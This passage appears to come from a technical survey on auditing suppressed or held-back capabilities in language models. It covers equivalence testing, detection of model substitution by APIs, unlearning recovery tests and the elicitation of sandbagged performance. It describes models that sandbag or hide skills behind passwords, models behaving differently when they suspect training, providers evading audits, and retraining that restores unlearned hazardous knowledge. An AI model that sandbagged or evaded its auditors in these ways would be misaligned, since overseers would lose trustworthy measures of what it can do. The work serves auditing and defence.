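To measure the loss on a protected task, the auditor gives the suppressed model and the reference checkpoint the same $N$ questions. The loss is $(b-c)/N$, where $b$ is the number of questions that only the reference checkpoint gets right and $c$ is the number that only the suppressed model gets right. Questions on which the models agree cancel out, so the uncertainty depends mainly on how often they disagree. It is usually much smaller than if the auditor compared two separate averages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this pairing whenever two models answer the same questions.

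Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used this idea to test for degradation in *When LLMs get significantly worse*. If a change did no harm, each disagreement is equally likely to be in either direction, so $b$ should be distributed like the number of heads in $b+c$ fair coin tosses. With enough questions, they could attribute a fall of only 0.3 points to real degradation.

Failing to detect harm with that test doesn't show that the model is unharmed. Suppose that on 1,000 questions the suppressed model loses 66 correct answers and gains 54, a net loss of 1.2 points. If losses and gains were equally likely, 66 or more of the 120 changes would be losses about one time in six, so the auditor has no good evidence of damage. But the 90% confidence interval runs from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 3.0, so with a tolerance of 2 points the auditor can't certify the model either. People often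 overlook this distinction. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performed as well as the original and found that none had declared a tolerance in advance.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the loss exceeds the tolerance, and the model passes only if the data rule that out. In practice, the whole 90% confidence interval has to lie within the tolerance. Singh gives a formula for the number of questions:

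$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\,\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2$$

Here $p_d$ is the share of questions on which the models disagree, and $m$ is the tolerance. The 1.645 sets a 5% limit on the chance of passing a model that should fail, and the 0.842 gives an unharmed model an 80% chance of passing. Across 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals, the typical disagreement was 12%. At that rate, with a tolerance of 2 points, the formula gives a test size of 1,855 questions.

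The figure of 1,855 questions is right if the auditor only has to rule out a loss of more than 2 points, but Singh presents it for the claim that performance has moved by less than 2 points in either direction. Because that claim requires ruling out a gain as well as a loss, an unchanged model would pass only about 60% of the time with 1,855 questions. Raising the pass rate to 80% takes about 2,570 questions, because 1.282 replaces 0.842 in the formula.

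If the suppression lowered the model's true score by 1 point, the tolerance leaves only 1 point to spare, and the auditor needs four times as many questions, about 7,420. Halving the tolerance has the same effect. Models may also disagree more often on tasks close to the target, so the auditor should estimate $p_d$ from a small trial before choosing the number of questions.

Related questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. An auditor may write five questions about one passage, or five versions of one question, and a model that fails the first will often fail the rest. In one reading test that Miller analysed, accounting for this tripled the uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) addresses this by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases. It also includes a null test that compares two samples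 from the same model. The null test is useful in any scope audit because Kübler and colleagues found that rounding errors can change some of a model's answers even when its settings should make it fully predictable. If two samples from the reference checkpoint differ by 2 points, a 2-point loss in the suppressed model is not evidence that the suppression has spread beyond its intended scope.

Testing many domains also makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose an auditor looks for damage in 20 unharmed domains and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Holm's correction reduces this to 5%. It ranks the results by strength and requires the strongest to be significant at 0.05/20, the next at 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first that fails.

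An auditor who certifies a model only when every domain is within tolerance needs no correction for testing many domains, because a model with even one bad domain would pass at most 5% of the time. But an unharmed model with an 80% chance of passing in each of 20 independent domains would pass all of them only about 1% of the time. Raising that overall chance to 80% takes roughly 4,640 questions per domain at the typical rate of disagreement. Developers therefore have a practical reason to protect a few broad groups of tasks instead of dozens of narrow ones.

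A real loss can still be in scope. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, tested whether 12 models' scores in the two languages were equivalent, with a tolerance of 10 points. All 12 passed after Holm's correction, but a separate test detected a difference in four of them, of at most 4.8 points.

### Testing an API from outside

Outside testers, like those who evaluated Fable 5, rarely have a reference checkpoint. They can still check whether an API gives them the same model on every topic, using methods researchers developed to catch providers who secretly serve a cheaper model.

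Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several answers to each prompt from the API and from a trusted copy of the model, then measure how similar the answers are, position by position. If both sources run the same model, an API answer should resemble the trusted copy's answers as much as those resemble one another. With about ten answers per prompt and 25 prompts, the test typically detected a changed model 77.4% of the time. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in 2024, at less than a dollar each, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

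For a model whose weights aren't public, testers can use the API's earlier answers as the reference. This reveals a suppression that the developer adds later, but not one that was there from the start.

To find which topics a suppression affects, a tester should run the comparison separately for each one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) made a similar comparison for unofficial resellers of commercial models, checking their answers against the official API's on mathematics, science and two sets of harmful requests. A mismatch only on security questions would suggest that the provider treats those requests differently. If the answers match, that result applies only to the prompts tested.

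A mismatch also doesn't mean that the model got worse. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 examples of code and detected the change in its continuations of Wikipedia articles. A suppression in the weights could likewise alter a model's wording on every topic without lowering its scores, so this test can't replace the accuracy tests in rings.

A random sample will rarely catch a narrow limit. If a provider interferes with 0.03% of requests, as Anthropic estimated for Fable 5's hidden limit, a random sample of 200 has about a 6% chance of containing even one. Larger-scale substitution is also hard to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026) found that other tests, once adjusted to tolerate legitimate differences in settings, could not detect a provider that swapped the model in 10% of 200 requests. A different temperature or system prompt shifts all the answers together, whereas a substitute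 model produces individual answers that look wrong for the claimed model at any temperature, and *API-TAIL*'s own method relies on this difference. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also estimates the share of requests that a provider sends elsewhere.

Testers who ignore legitimate differences in settings risk wrongly accusing a provider of substituting one model for another. *AgentProv* (2026) found that text-based tests can make this mistake, and instead compares which tools a model chooses in fixed situations. It detected substitution in all 630 pairs of models it tried.

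A dishonest provider can also evade an audit by recognising its prompts. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that if the prompts look unusual, the provider can send them to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. Random snippets of Wikipedia are easy to spot. Questions that real users have asked about each topic are harder to recognise, and they also test the requests on which a poorly targeted suppression would do the most harm.

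## What recovery tests show about removal and masking

A model can stay within its declared scope and still have the whole suppressed capability in its weights. An auditor can check for this with a recovery test. If a little training restores the skill, the suppression only masked it. If restoring it takes as much training as teaching a model that never had it, the suppression removed it. To draw either conclusion, the auditor has to know how much of the improvement is new learning and how fast a model that never had the skill would improve.

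### Training on some facts and testing on others

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) criticises common tests of unlearning because retraining can also teach a model things it never knew. It argues that a test should therefore add as little information to the model as possible.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, got around the problem by using facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the exact years of events in the 20th century. Their definition of removal is strict. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights of the trained model and $U$ the unlearning method. The method has removed the fact only if

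$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. If it is zero, nobody could tell from the unlearned weights whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by experiment. They divide the facts into five parts and unlearn all of them. They then retrain the model on four parts and test it on the fifth. The four parts can't teach the model the fifth. But if unlearning only made the model hold back on questions of this kind, training it to answer some of them should also bring back its answers to the rest. The result is a recovery rate:

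$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth part after retraining}}{\text{original model's accuracy on the fifth part after the same retraining}}$$

They applied three methods to Llama 3 8B: RMU, gradient ascent balanced by ordinary training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% whenever unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. Even when they applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the dates.

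Guessing can make a recovery rate look higher than it should, because it gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original model scores 65% after retraining, guessing gives a recovery rate of 38%. A recovery rate of 88% then means a score of about 57%, which is 80% of the way from 25% to 65%. That is still far too high for a method that is supposed to remove knowledge.

To check the design, Deeb and Roger invented names and gave them random birth years. A model that had never seen any of them scored at most 31.2% on the fifth part after training on the other four, so the training taught it little or nothing about the test questions. They then taught a model all the birth years by fine-tuning and tried to make it unlearn them. This time, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, close to what guessing would give. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds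 knowledge in a shallow way that is easy to reverse. An auditor should therefore discount a developer's tests on invented facts, because real suppressions target knowledge from pretraining.

Two other studies from 2024 found that retraining can restore unlearned knowledge even when the retraining data doesn't contain it. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) made a model unlearn the Harry Potter books, then retrained it on excerpts with every mention of Hermione Granger removed. When they had unlearned the books only lightly, the model produced her name again in more than 70% of tests. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) retrained an RMU model on just ten examples from the retain set. Its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose from 29.9% to 61.6%, close to the original model's 64.4%. Ten harmless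 passages cannot teach a model virology, so the model must still have had the knowledge after unlearning.

### Comparing with a model that never had the skill

Auditors can't use independent facts for most skills. Deeb and Roger give programming as an example: it is hard to divide the skill into parts so that practising one doesn't help with another. The same is true of writing exploits. For a skill, the auditor needs a control, a model trained on the same data with the relevant documents filtered out. The useful figure is then

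$$\rho = \frac{N_{\text{suppressed}}}{N_{\text{filtered}}}$$

where each $N$ is the amount of training that a model needs to reach the level of the reference checkpoint. A value near 0 means that the suppressed model relearns far faster than an ignorant one, so the suppression masked the skill. A value near 1 means that the two learn at the same speed.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that testing behaviour is no substitute for comparing how quickly models learn a capability they appear to lack. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. As a control, they trained a third model from random weights to copy the same outputs. When they taught all three Korean, the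 formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same speed. A similar experiment on multiplication and division had the same result. Testing the models' answers before the retraining could not have revealed this difference, because the answers were practically the same.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on how a filtered model behaves under heavy retraining. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For the most heavily filtered one, they dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about such threats, in about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted the fine-tuning throughout, while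 earlier defences applied after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

The finding of resistance applies only up to the point where the experiment stopped. The retraining took about 17 hours on two processors and used roughly 0.06% as many tokens as the pretraining, so a well-funded group could do far more. O'Brien and colleagues also retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' knowledge of biological threats did not change, but models that had undergone circuit breaking soon recovered theirs. This is a good first test for an auditor because it takes little compute and harmless articles can't teach the missing subject.

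The questions in a recovery test affect the result as much as the training does. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so retraining may raise a model's score without teaching it any biology. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also scored each answer separately so that the model could not compare them. An auditor who skips these steps may mistake a new test-taking trick for a recovered skill.

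A small filtered control would give a misleading picture of how a large ignorant model learns, because filtering has a greater effect on larger models. Auditors will be tempted to use a small one anyway, since a filtered control needs its own pretraining run. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed only about one thirtieth of the computing power to predict medical text as well as a model trained without the medical documents. It needed less than one seven-thousandth to match a model trained with individual medical tokens filtered out. The gap was much narrower in small models. Roland and colleagues also found that filtering has a greater effect on larger models.

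### How newer unlearning methods have done

Later methods have done much better on the independent-facts test. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B with filtered versions of Deeb and Roger's question sets. One of the methods they tested, MLP Breaking, pushes the outputs of the model's MLP blocks away from their original directions on the forget set. They combined it with CIR, an existing technique that filters each weight update, and with their own Minor Component Unlearning (MCU).

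| Method | Cybersecurity: unlearned, retrained | Biology: unlearned, retrained | MMLU after cybersecurity unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7%, 54.6% | 26.7%, 49.8% | 52.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3%, 55.8% | 29.9%, 58.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2%, 37.2% | 22.1%, 29.7% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9%, 31.6% | 22.8%, 26.4% | 64.7% |

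On cybersecurity, retraining brought the RMU model 91% of the way from guessing back to the original score, but it brought the model with both additions only 20% of the way. That model's 6.6 points above guessing may be partly chance. Deeb and Roger put the uncertainty of their own accuracy figures at up to 5.5 points. The two additions also barely lowered the MMLU score.

Xiao and colleagues explain the difference by looking at where unlearning changes a model's activations. The activations vary a lot along a few directions, which carry what many texts have in common, and only slightly along the many others. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the few important directions, and retraining on similar text quickly changes them back. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of the change along direction $k$ that retraining reverses is about

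$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along that direction, $T$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance therefore takes a hundred times as many steps to recover. MCU removes the main directions from the calculation, so that the unlearning has to work through the minor ones. This makes recovery slow, but a slow recovery isn't evidence that the information has gone. Xiao and colleagues designed MCU to withstand this kind of retraining, and a method can pass a test it was built for while the knowledge remains accessible in some other way.

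Some recent unlearning methods do not fully withstand retraining. *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that beat seven others on an AI judge's combined score in a test on invented authors, but its results worsened when the researchers retrained the model once on the forget set. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports a method whose model relearned the data more slowly than models treated with gradient ascent or NPO, though faster than a model retrained without the data. Both tests retrained on the forget set itself, so some of the recovery was new learning. Both also used invented facts, which Deeb and Roger's results on birth years suggest may make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

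Developers can also transfer the behaviour of an unlearned model to a new one. Lee and colleagues applied three standard unlearning methods, then trained a network with random weights to copy the result. The new network copied the unlearned behaviour without picking up the knowledge still hidden in the original, and in some cases it relearned about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. A variant that partly scrambles the old weights instead of starting again matched filtering at its strongest setting, with 60% to 80% of the computing power. The main experiments used very small models, but companies routinely train smaller models to copy larger ones, so they could add an unlearning step at little extra cost.

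In November 2026, a new method complicated the comparison with a filtered model. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data, then used some of the removed documents for gradient ascent once every 50 steps during pretraining. They measured how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model:

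| Model with about 1 billion parameters | Tokens needed | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered documents | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Filtered documents, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Filtered tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Filtered documents with gradient ascent during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

The last model took 20 times as much training as one that had never read the documents. For a model with 113 million parameters, the ratio was only 3. A model can't know less about the subject than one that never read the documents, so if $\rho$ is far above 1, something in the model's weights must make the subject harder to learn. That obstacle could in principle also slow the recovery of knowledge the model still has. Slow relearning is therefore weaker evidence of removal if the developer trained the model to resist relearning.

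All four figures are far smaller than the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used, probably because Glarou and Jaggi measured text prediction, and a model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style. They also compared each retrained model with an unfiltered model that had received no extra training. An auditor should retrain the comparison model too, as Deeb and Roger did, and measure the suppressed skill itself. Otherwise, the test will mostly show how fast a model adapts to a new kind of document.

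### Predicting resistance from the weights

Retraining several models takes time, so researchers have looked for signs of resistance in the weights. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, used image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch for a perfect control. They made the classifiers unlearn unusual pictures of aeroplanes, because a model can often recognise typical ones without having seen them. Most methods lowered accuracy on the forgotten pictures to about 50%. Further training on only the retain set raised it to nearly 100% under several methods, while the control stayed at about 50%.

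They found two signs that predicted which methods would resist. One is the distance $\|\theta_u - \theta_0\|_2$ between the unlearned weights $\theta_u$ and the original weights $\theta_0$. Methods that moved the weights further were generally harder to reverse. The other is linear mode connectivity, which concerns the models on a straight line between the two:

$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_0 + \lambda\,\theta_u, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

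If these intermediate models all work well, the unlearned model is still in the same region of good solutions as the original, and training can easily carry it back. If accuracy collapses partway, a barrier separates them. Siddiqui and colleagues found a barrier for the control and the more resistant methods, but not for the easily reversed ones. Distance between the weights predicted resistance to recovery better than the presence of a barrier did. A model they trained specifically to create a barrier stayed fairly close to the original and resisted less than models they had pushed far away.

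Distance works less well for language models. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, point out that adding random noise also moves the weights a long way, and may simply wreck the model. Their alternative, FRAG, takes into account which weights moved:

$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D)$$

$D$ lists the squared change in every weight. $F$ lists how important each weight is for the forget set relative to the retain set, and $R$ lists the reverse. A high value means that unlearning mostly changed weights that matter for the forbidden subject. Training on harmless text barely changes those weights, because it hardly activates the inputs they act on. This reasoning is weaker when an attacker also has forbidden text, so Chen and colleagues tested FRAG against retraining on both kinds of text.

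Across 30 unlearned models, the rank correlation between FRAG and the amount of recovery was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for distance. A perfect predictor would score −1, meaning that models with higher scores always recovered less. Some of the models were made with a pruning method that Chen and colleagues had built on the same principle as FRAG. Without those models, the correlations were −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for distance. FRAG separates targeted changes from diffuse ones better than it ranks the diffuse methods, which include RMU, NPO and gradient ascent.

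On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, their pruning method lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 58.3% to 42.9%, and retraining on harmless text did not restore it. But the model's MMLU accuracy also fell, from 78.8% to 66.8%, a loss that would go beyond almost any declared scope. Siddiqui and colleagues found a similar trade-off in image classifiers, where the methods most resistant to recovery had the lowest accuracy on ordinary pictures.

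An auditor needs both the original and the suppressed weights to calculate either measure. Neither can replace a recovery test, and a developer who knows the auditor will check distance can easily increase it by adding noise to the weights. The measures are more useful for deciding which of several versions to retrain first, or for spotting a claim of removal that rests on a very small change to the weights.

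### Recovery does not show who masked the skill

A skill that returns after a little unrelated training was still in the weights, but its return doesn't show how it was masked. Łucki and colleagues trained two models on the same ten harmless examples. They had previously trained one to refuse questions about hazardous biology, and its accuracy rose from 27.9% to 57.0%. The other had been unlearned with NPO, and its accuracy rose from 29.5% to 52.7%. An auditor who saw only these figures could not tell which model had undergone unlearning and which had learned to refuse.

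A model that holds back on its own can recover in the same way. When Jang and colleagues told a model to underperform and then rewarded good performance, it returned to normal within 100 training steps. Authorised but shallow unlearning could produce much the same recovery curve. If the developer promised removal in the declared scope, fast recovery shows that the claim is wrong, whatever caused the masking. If the developer promised only that ordinary users would not see the skill, fast recovery is consistent with that promise, and the auditor can't tell from it whether the model is also holding back.

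Fast recovery may be too harsh a test of removal for skills and for facts that fit a pattern. Even if a developer somehow cut every fact about a subject out of a model, a little related training might quickly restore them, because the model could infer them from what it still knows. This is much less of a concern for independent facts, because the model cannot work out which of four years is correct from its remaining knowledge. Even complete removal offers little protection if anyone can reverse it in an afternoon.

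### When a skill does not come back

Failure to recover a skill may only mean that the auditor used the wrong training settings. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. They recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model, but only after searching extensively over learning rates and training lengths. Another such defence, TAR, is vulnerable to training with adapters. An auditor therefore has to try several kinds of training and report the one that recovered the most, as Lee and colleagues did. Longer training can recover less, as Hu and colleagues found when recovery of titles by invented authors declined after about 40 steps.

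The independent-facts test can also miss knowledge if a model suppresses each fact separately. The test depends on suppression being general enough that retraining on some facts also restores others. If a model suppressed each fact in a different part of the network, Deeb and Roger expect that retraining on four groups of facts might leave the fifth hidden. They tried to build a difficult case by teaching a model birth years in the first half of its layers and suppressing selected ones in the second half. Retraining raised accuracy on the suppressed birth years from 35% to 83%. The test worked in this case, but one artificial example is weak evidence of what a large model might do.

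A hidden trigger is more worrying. Public discussion of Deeb and Roger's work has raised the possibility that a developer might one day combine a password lock with strong resistance to fine-tuning. Such a model would show the skill only to someone who knew the password, and fine-tuning would not restore it. The independent-facts test would then count the information as removed even though all of it was still in the weights.

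This was a remote possibility in 2024, when a determined tester could break every known defence against fine-tuning, but it is less remote now. Nobody has shown that the methods of Xiao and colleagues or Glarou and Jaggi could protect a password lock, but each advance in resistance to fine-tuning makes a failed recovery test less informative. Because a trigger cannot unlock something the model never learned, the test is most convincing when the developer can also show that the relevant documents never entered the training data.

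Even then, the result covers only knowledge stored in the model. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models questions about biological threats along with a passage containing the answer, the models did well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages.

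## Eliciting performance that is held back

An auditor who suspects that a model is holding back wants to find the best score the model can reach. The available methods depend on whether the auditor can only send text and read the answers, or can also train the model or change its internals as it runs. Researchers test these methods mostly on model organisms, where they know what score a successful method should reach.

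### Prompts, examples and repeated attempts

With text access, an auditor can reword the instructions, add worked examples to the prompt, or write the first words of the answer for the model to continue (prefilling). The prompt must not supply the skill being tested. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) give the example of translating French words, where it is fair to ask the model to act as a professional translator but not to paste in a French dictionary.

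The same technique can raise one model's score and lower another's. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) told four open models to answer MMLU questions wrongly and then tried to restore their accuracy. Five worked examples raised Qwen3-32B from 27.3% to 73.0% but lowered Mistral-24B from 24.3% to 15.6%. Prefilling raised Qwen3-32B's score by 40.5 points and lowered GPT-OSS-20B's by 5. An auditor therefore learns little from a prompt that fails to raise a score.

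A rise in performance can also mislead auditors. In Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, the blue team tried worked examples and 16 other system prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly. Two harmless models gained more from this than the model that held back on most tasks. Even irrelevant prompts helped some harmless models, and different models responded to different prompts, so trying the prompts on a trusted model first gave a misleading baseline.

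The auditor can also ask the same question many times. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ at each attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model succeeds on each independent attempt with probability $p = 0.05$, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 92%. The auditor must be able to recognise a success, for instance by running the code the model wrote. Repeated sampling is useless for multiple-choice questions, because ten random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 94% of the time.

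A majority vote avoids that problem. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) found that a vote over 50 answers consistently improved the trained models tested. But a vote favours whatever the model does most often. If a model deliberately picks the same wrong option in 60% of its attempts, voting will almost always return that option.

No prompt can bring out a skill that a developer successfully filtered out of the training data. If the developer only masked the skill or blocked it with a classifier, a reworded prompt might get past the suppression, and the score would rise just as it would for a model that had stopped holding back. None of these prompting experiments included a case of sanctioned suppression for comparison.

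### What a few demonstrations restore

Greenblatt and colleagues introduced password-locked models to find out when fine-tuning brings out a hidden skill. They took a capable model and a much weaker one, and trained the capable model on two sets of examples:

$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x,\ y_{\text{weak}})\}\ \cup\ \{(\text{password}+x+\text{password},\ y_{\text{strong}})\}$$

Here $x$ is a problem, $y_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak model's answer and $y_{\text{strong}}$ is a good answer. The resulting model imitates the weak one by default, but does well when the password appears before and after the problem. The researchers test each elicitation method without the password, and the target is the model's score with the password.

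Greenblatt and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters to imitate the programming of one with 1 billion, then fine-tuned it on correct solutions written by GPT-4. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, one demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, required a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a whole solution.

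The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the researchers trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, they became better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their password scores, however many answers they trained on. This seriously limits the method for skills in which a model has overtaken people, because nobody can write demonstrations as good as the model's best work. It also weakens some past evaluations, such as those in which Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

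Training on one subject usually unlocked the others, even when each had its own password. An auditor who has demonstrations only for harmless tasks could use this, but whether it works depends on how broadly the model holds back. Taylor and colleagues trained one sandbagger to hold back on many tasks, and fine-tuning it on a single science answer raised its score on hacking puzzles by 17 points. Their other sandbagger held back only on the hacking puzzles, and training it on other tests barely changed its score on them. Training the two models not to refuse harmful requests didn't help, although it had worked in earlier studies that used training data closer to the tests.

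Demonstrations can also teach a model something new. One demonstration raised the second sandbagger's score on the hacking puzzles by about 35 points, while giving the model its password raised the score by only 13.

Fine-tuning is a poor way to distinguish sanctioned suppression from holding back, because it can undo both. Training on an unrelated subject might restore a model that was holding back on tests in general, but it would probably also undo a suppression of virology. Łucki and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ten harmless passages was enough to undo most of RMU's effect on biology questions.

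### Rewards instead of demonstrations

If nobody can write good demonstrations but someone can check the answers, the auditor can use reinforcement learning. Greenblatt and colleagues used a simple version called expert iteration. They had the locked model attempt 640 problems, trained it on 64 of its best answers, and repeated this 50 times.

The method restored most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining mistakes in code. It did worse in mathematics, because the locked model imitated a weak model that solved too few problems to provide many successes to reward. A model that had learned to output random tokens without the password did not recover at all. Exploration hacking, which Jang and colleagues studied, also depends on successes being too rare to reward.

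Mediocre demonstrations can supply some of the missing successes. When Greenblatt and colleagues combined them with reinforcement learning, the models often reached high accuracy in fewer steps. In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) similarly fine-tune on weak demonstrations and then apply reinforcement learning.

This approach can fail in two ways even if the model's attempts are varied enough to learn from. If the grader can't tell a good answer from a plausible one, the model may learn to satisfy the grader without doing its best work. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model might also perform well when it suspects it is in training and keep holding back otherwise.

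A score that stays flat under reinforcement learning could equally come from a model whose developer filtered the skill out of its training data. A model with a masked skill might improve under the same training if it still shows the skill occasionally. These studies did not use reinforcement learning to compare sanctioned suppression with holding back.

### Locks hardened by circuit breaking

A lock that researchers add by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to remove. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models with the lock from the beginning. Unlocking them took two to four times as much data, though the amount was still small.

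Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) made a more resistant model organism in *The Elicitation Game* by adding circuit breaking to a password lock, which trains the model's activations away from their original direction when the password is missing. They compared prompting, steering vectors and fine-tuning. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden skill from both ordinary password-locked models and circuit-broken ones, while steering failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model.

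Niyigaba and colleagues later tried more methods on the same kinds of organism, built from the base version of a Mistral model and from the "instruct" version, which has also learned to follow instructions. The table gives accuracy after each method:

| Method | Password-locked base | Password-locked instruct | Circuit-broken base | Circuit-broken instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
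| Five worked examples | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Noise in the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning an adapter | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

No method worked best on all four models. Fine-tuning did surprisingly badly on the password-locked models, possibly because there were too few demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions.

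The last row shows the method Niyigaba and colleagues developed. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another. The researchers recorded which heads' outputs varied together when a model tried to answer well and when it held back. They picked the heads that lost the most connections to their usual group and trained a small adjustment to those heads alone. They did not need the password to choose the heads. In the models that held back only because of their instructions, switching off the chosen heads recovered more performance than switching off random ones, and lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points.

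The circuit-broken models are the closest these experiments come to sanctioned suppression, because a developer might openly use circuit breaking to suppress a domain. Prefilling got 60.8% from one of them, so a similar response to prefilling from a commercial model would not show that the model was sandbagging. But these models also had a password lock underneath, which a developer's circuit breaking would normally not have.

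### Adding noise to the weights

Random changes to a model's weights usually make it worse. Tice and colleagues found that they can instead improve a model that is holding back, presumably because they disrupt the holding back before they damage the skill. The auditor needs the weights but no demonstrations, and replaces the weights $\theta$ with

$$\theta' = \theta + \sigma\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

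where $\varepsilon$ is a list of random numbers, one for each weight, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. After trying several strengths, the auditor calculates the improvement ratio

$$\xi = \frac{\text{highest accuracy at any noise level}}{\text{accuracy without noise}}$$

A rise from 40% to 50% gives a ratio of 1.25. When Taylor and colleagues tried a version of this after their auditing game, the ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where their models held back and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. Individual results varied so much that this difference would rarely show whether a model was holding back. Models that had only been told to do badly typically reached a ratio of about 2, so the method seems to work better on models instructed to underperform than on models trained to.

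The results of Niyigaba and colleagues fit that pattern. Noise raised Qwen3-32B's MMLU score from 27.3% to 56.5% when the model was following an instruction to fail. With noise, the circuit-broken models scored almost exactly 0%, below the 25% or so expected from guessing on a four-option test, probably because they had stopped giving valid answers.

Noise can also improve models whose performance isn't being held back. Gan and Isola found that random changes often raise scores on particular tasks, and more often in larger models. One model they improved, OLMo 3 7B, has public training data and methods, so they could check that nobody had deliberately trained it to underperform.

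In another test, on school mathematics, they made 3,000 noisy copies of a model with 3 billion parameters and let the best 50 vote on each answer. Better formatting accounted for 19.0 percentage points of the final accuracy, and correct answers to questions the original model had got wrong accounted for 12.3. A higher score after adding noise may therefore mean only that the original model had put its answers in the wrong place.

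Choosing the highest of several scores inflates the ratio further. If a model's score on 100 questions varies by chance around 50%, the best of ten runs will average about 58%, a ratio of about 1.15. An auditor can avoid this by choosing the noise on one set of questions and measuring the improvement on another.

None of these studies added noise to models whose capabilities a developer had suppressed with gradient ascent, NPO or RMU, so it is unclear how noise would affect sanctioned suppression. Noise shouldn't restore a skill the model never learned, but it might disrupt shallow unlearning just as it disrupts an instruction to fail. Its failure on circuit-broken models suggests that it would not restore some masked skills.

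### Editing the decision to hold back

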